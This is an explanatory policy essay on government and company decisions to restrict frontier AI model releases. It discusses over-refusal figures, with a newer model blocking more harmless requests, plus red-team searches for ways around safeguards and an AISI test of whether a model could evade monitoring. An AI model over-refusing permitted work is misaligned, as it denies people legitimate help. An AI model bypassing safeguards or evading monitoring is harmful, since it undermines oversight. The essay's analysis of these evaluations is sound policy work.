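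In August, Anthropic justified the broad block by saying that Fable "could provide significant uplift" to somebody developing a biological weapon, which sounds as if the danger had been shown. The August post contains no trial results that would justify a claim that strong. In September, Anthropic described the evidence about its current models only as uncertain, which sounds more like a danger that had not been ruled out.

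In SecureBio's tests of OpenAI's models, GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9 percent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also blocked 4.7 percent of harmless requests, up from 1 percent. If there were a thousand harmless requests for every harmful one, the newer model would block about 220 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stopped. That could be worth it to stop a capable attacker if the harmless requests were homework questions, but not to stop a curious teenager if they came from vaccine researchers.

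### Companies judging themselves

OpenAI wrote the Critical threshold and ran most of the tests. Its leadership then decided that the company's safeguards were good enough, after an internal group made a recommendation. The full safeguards report is private because it could help attackers, which is a reasonable concern, but keeping it private also protects the company's decision from public scrutiny.

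Stelling and colleagues found little independent oversight in the safety policies of twelve companies. Seven scored zero for involving internal auditors. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The scores measure what companies promise in writing, so a company may do better in practice, but outsiders cannot hold it to things it never promised. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own policy, but this penalty does not apply to writing a weak policy.

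Outside testers provide a partial check, though they have no vote on the release. Four private firms looked for serious ways around Astra's safeguards and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. AISI also examined whether the model could evade monitoring, but had too little time to finish its tests on agents. OpenAI's willingness to give its own product the worst possible rating counts in its favor, but it would be a better test of the system if the company concluded that its safeguards were inadequate when it wanted to launch.

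### A licensing system without published criteria

The government could provide the missing independent judge, but its actions in June were less transparent than the companies' own decisions. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and that CAISI does such assessments for the department. Yet Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and considers them "extraordinarily strong". The department may have had secret information that explains the difference.

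Kessler also said that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the route in the June order. The framework is hard to call voluntary when an official describes the penalty for not using it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes this complaint, and *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, which is friendlier to the technology industry, reaches a similar conclusion. Just Security argues that a mandatory permit system would need either an existing legal power that the order doesn't invoke or a new law from Congress. Export-control experts also doubted that the department could apply export law to models that customers only reach over the internet.

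The government has reason to act quickly and in private, because a serious flaw in a model's safeguards could lead to damage within days, and publishing the details would help attackers find the flaw. The government could still publish the standard it applies without revealing those details, as OpenAI did with the Critical threshold. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls for the department to explain the threat, what a company must do to resolve it and whether other models would face the same treatment.

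Anthropic has proposed part of such a standard with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The standard would score each method of bypassing a model's safeguards on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score low on added ability. It also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a law with clear and fair rules. Many developers would not accept that, but the summer's events help explain why Anthropic wants written rules.

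### Open-weight models

None of these measures can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. RANE warns that limits on American models could slow innovation and help Chinese competitors. The Amazon task is a small example of this problem, because the government made a product unavailable worldwide over something that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could also do.

In the earlier formula, *H* is only the harm that a restriction would prevent. Suppose the total harm from an attack is 100 times the cost of the restriction, but attackers could do 90 percent of that harm with an open-weight model instead. Then *H* is only ten times the cost, and the chance of danger needed to justify the restriction rises from about 1 percent to about 9 percent.

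This is a good argument against restricting abilities that are already freely available, but a weaker one against restricting what only the newest closed models can do. Open-weight models take months to catch up in cyber, and defenders can use that time to fix their systems. Developers and officials should therefore keep checking whether a restriction still prevents anything. Anthropic compared Fable with eight other models in less than three weeks, and CAISI could run the same kind of comparison whenever a strong open-weight model comes out.
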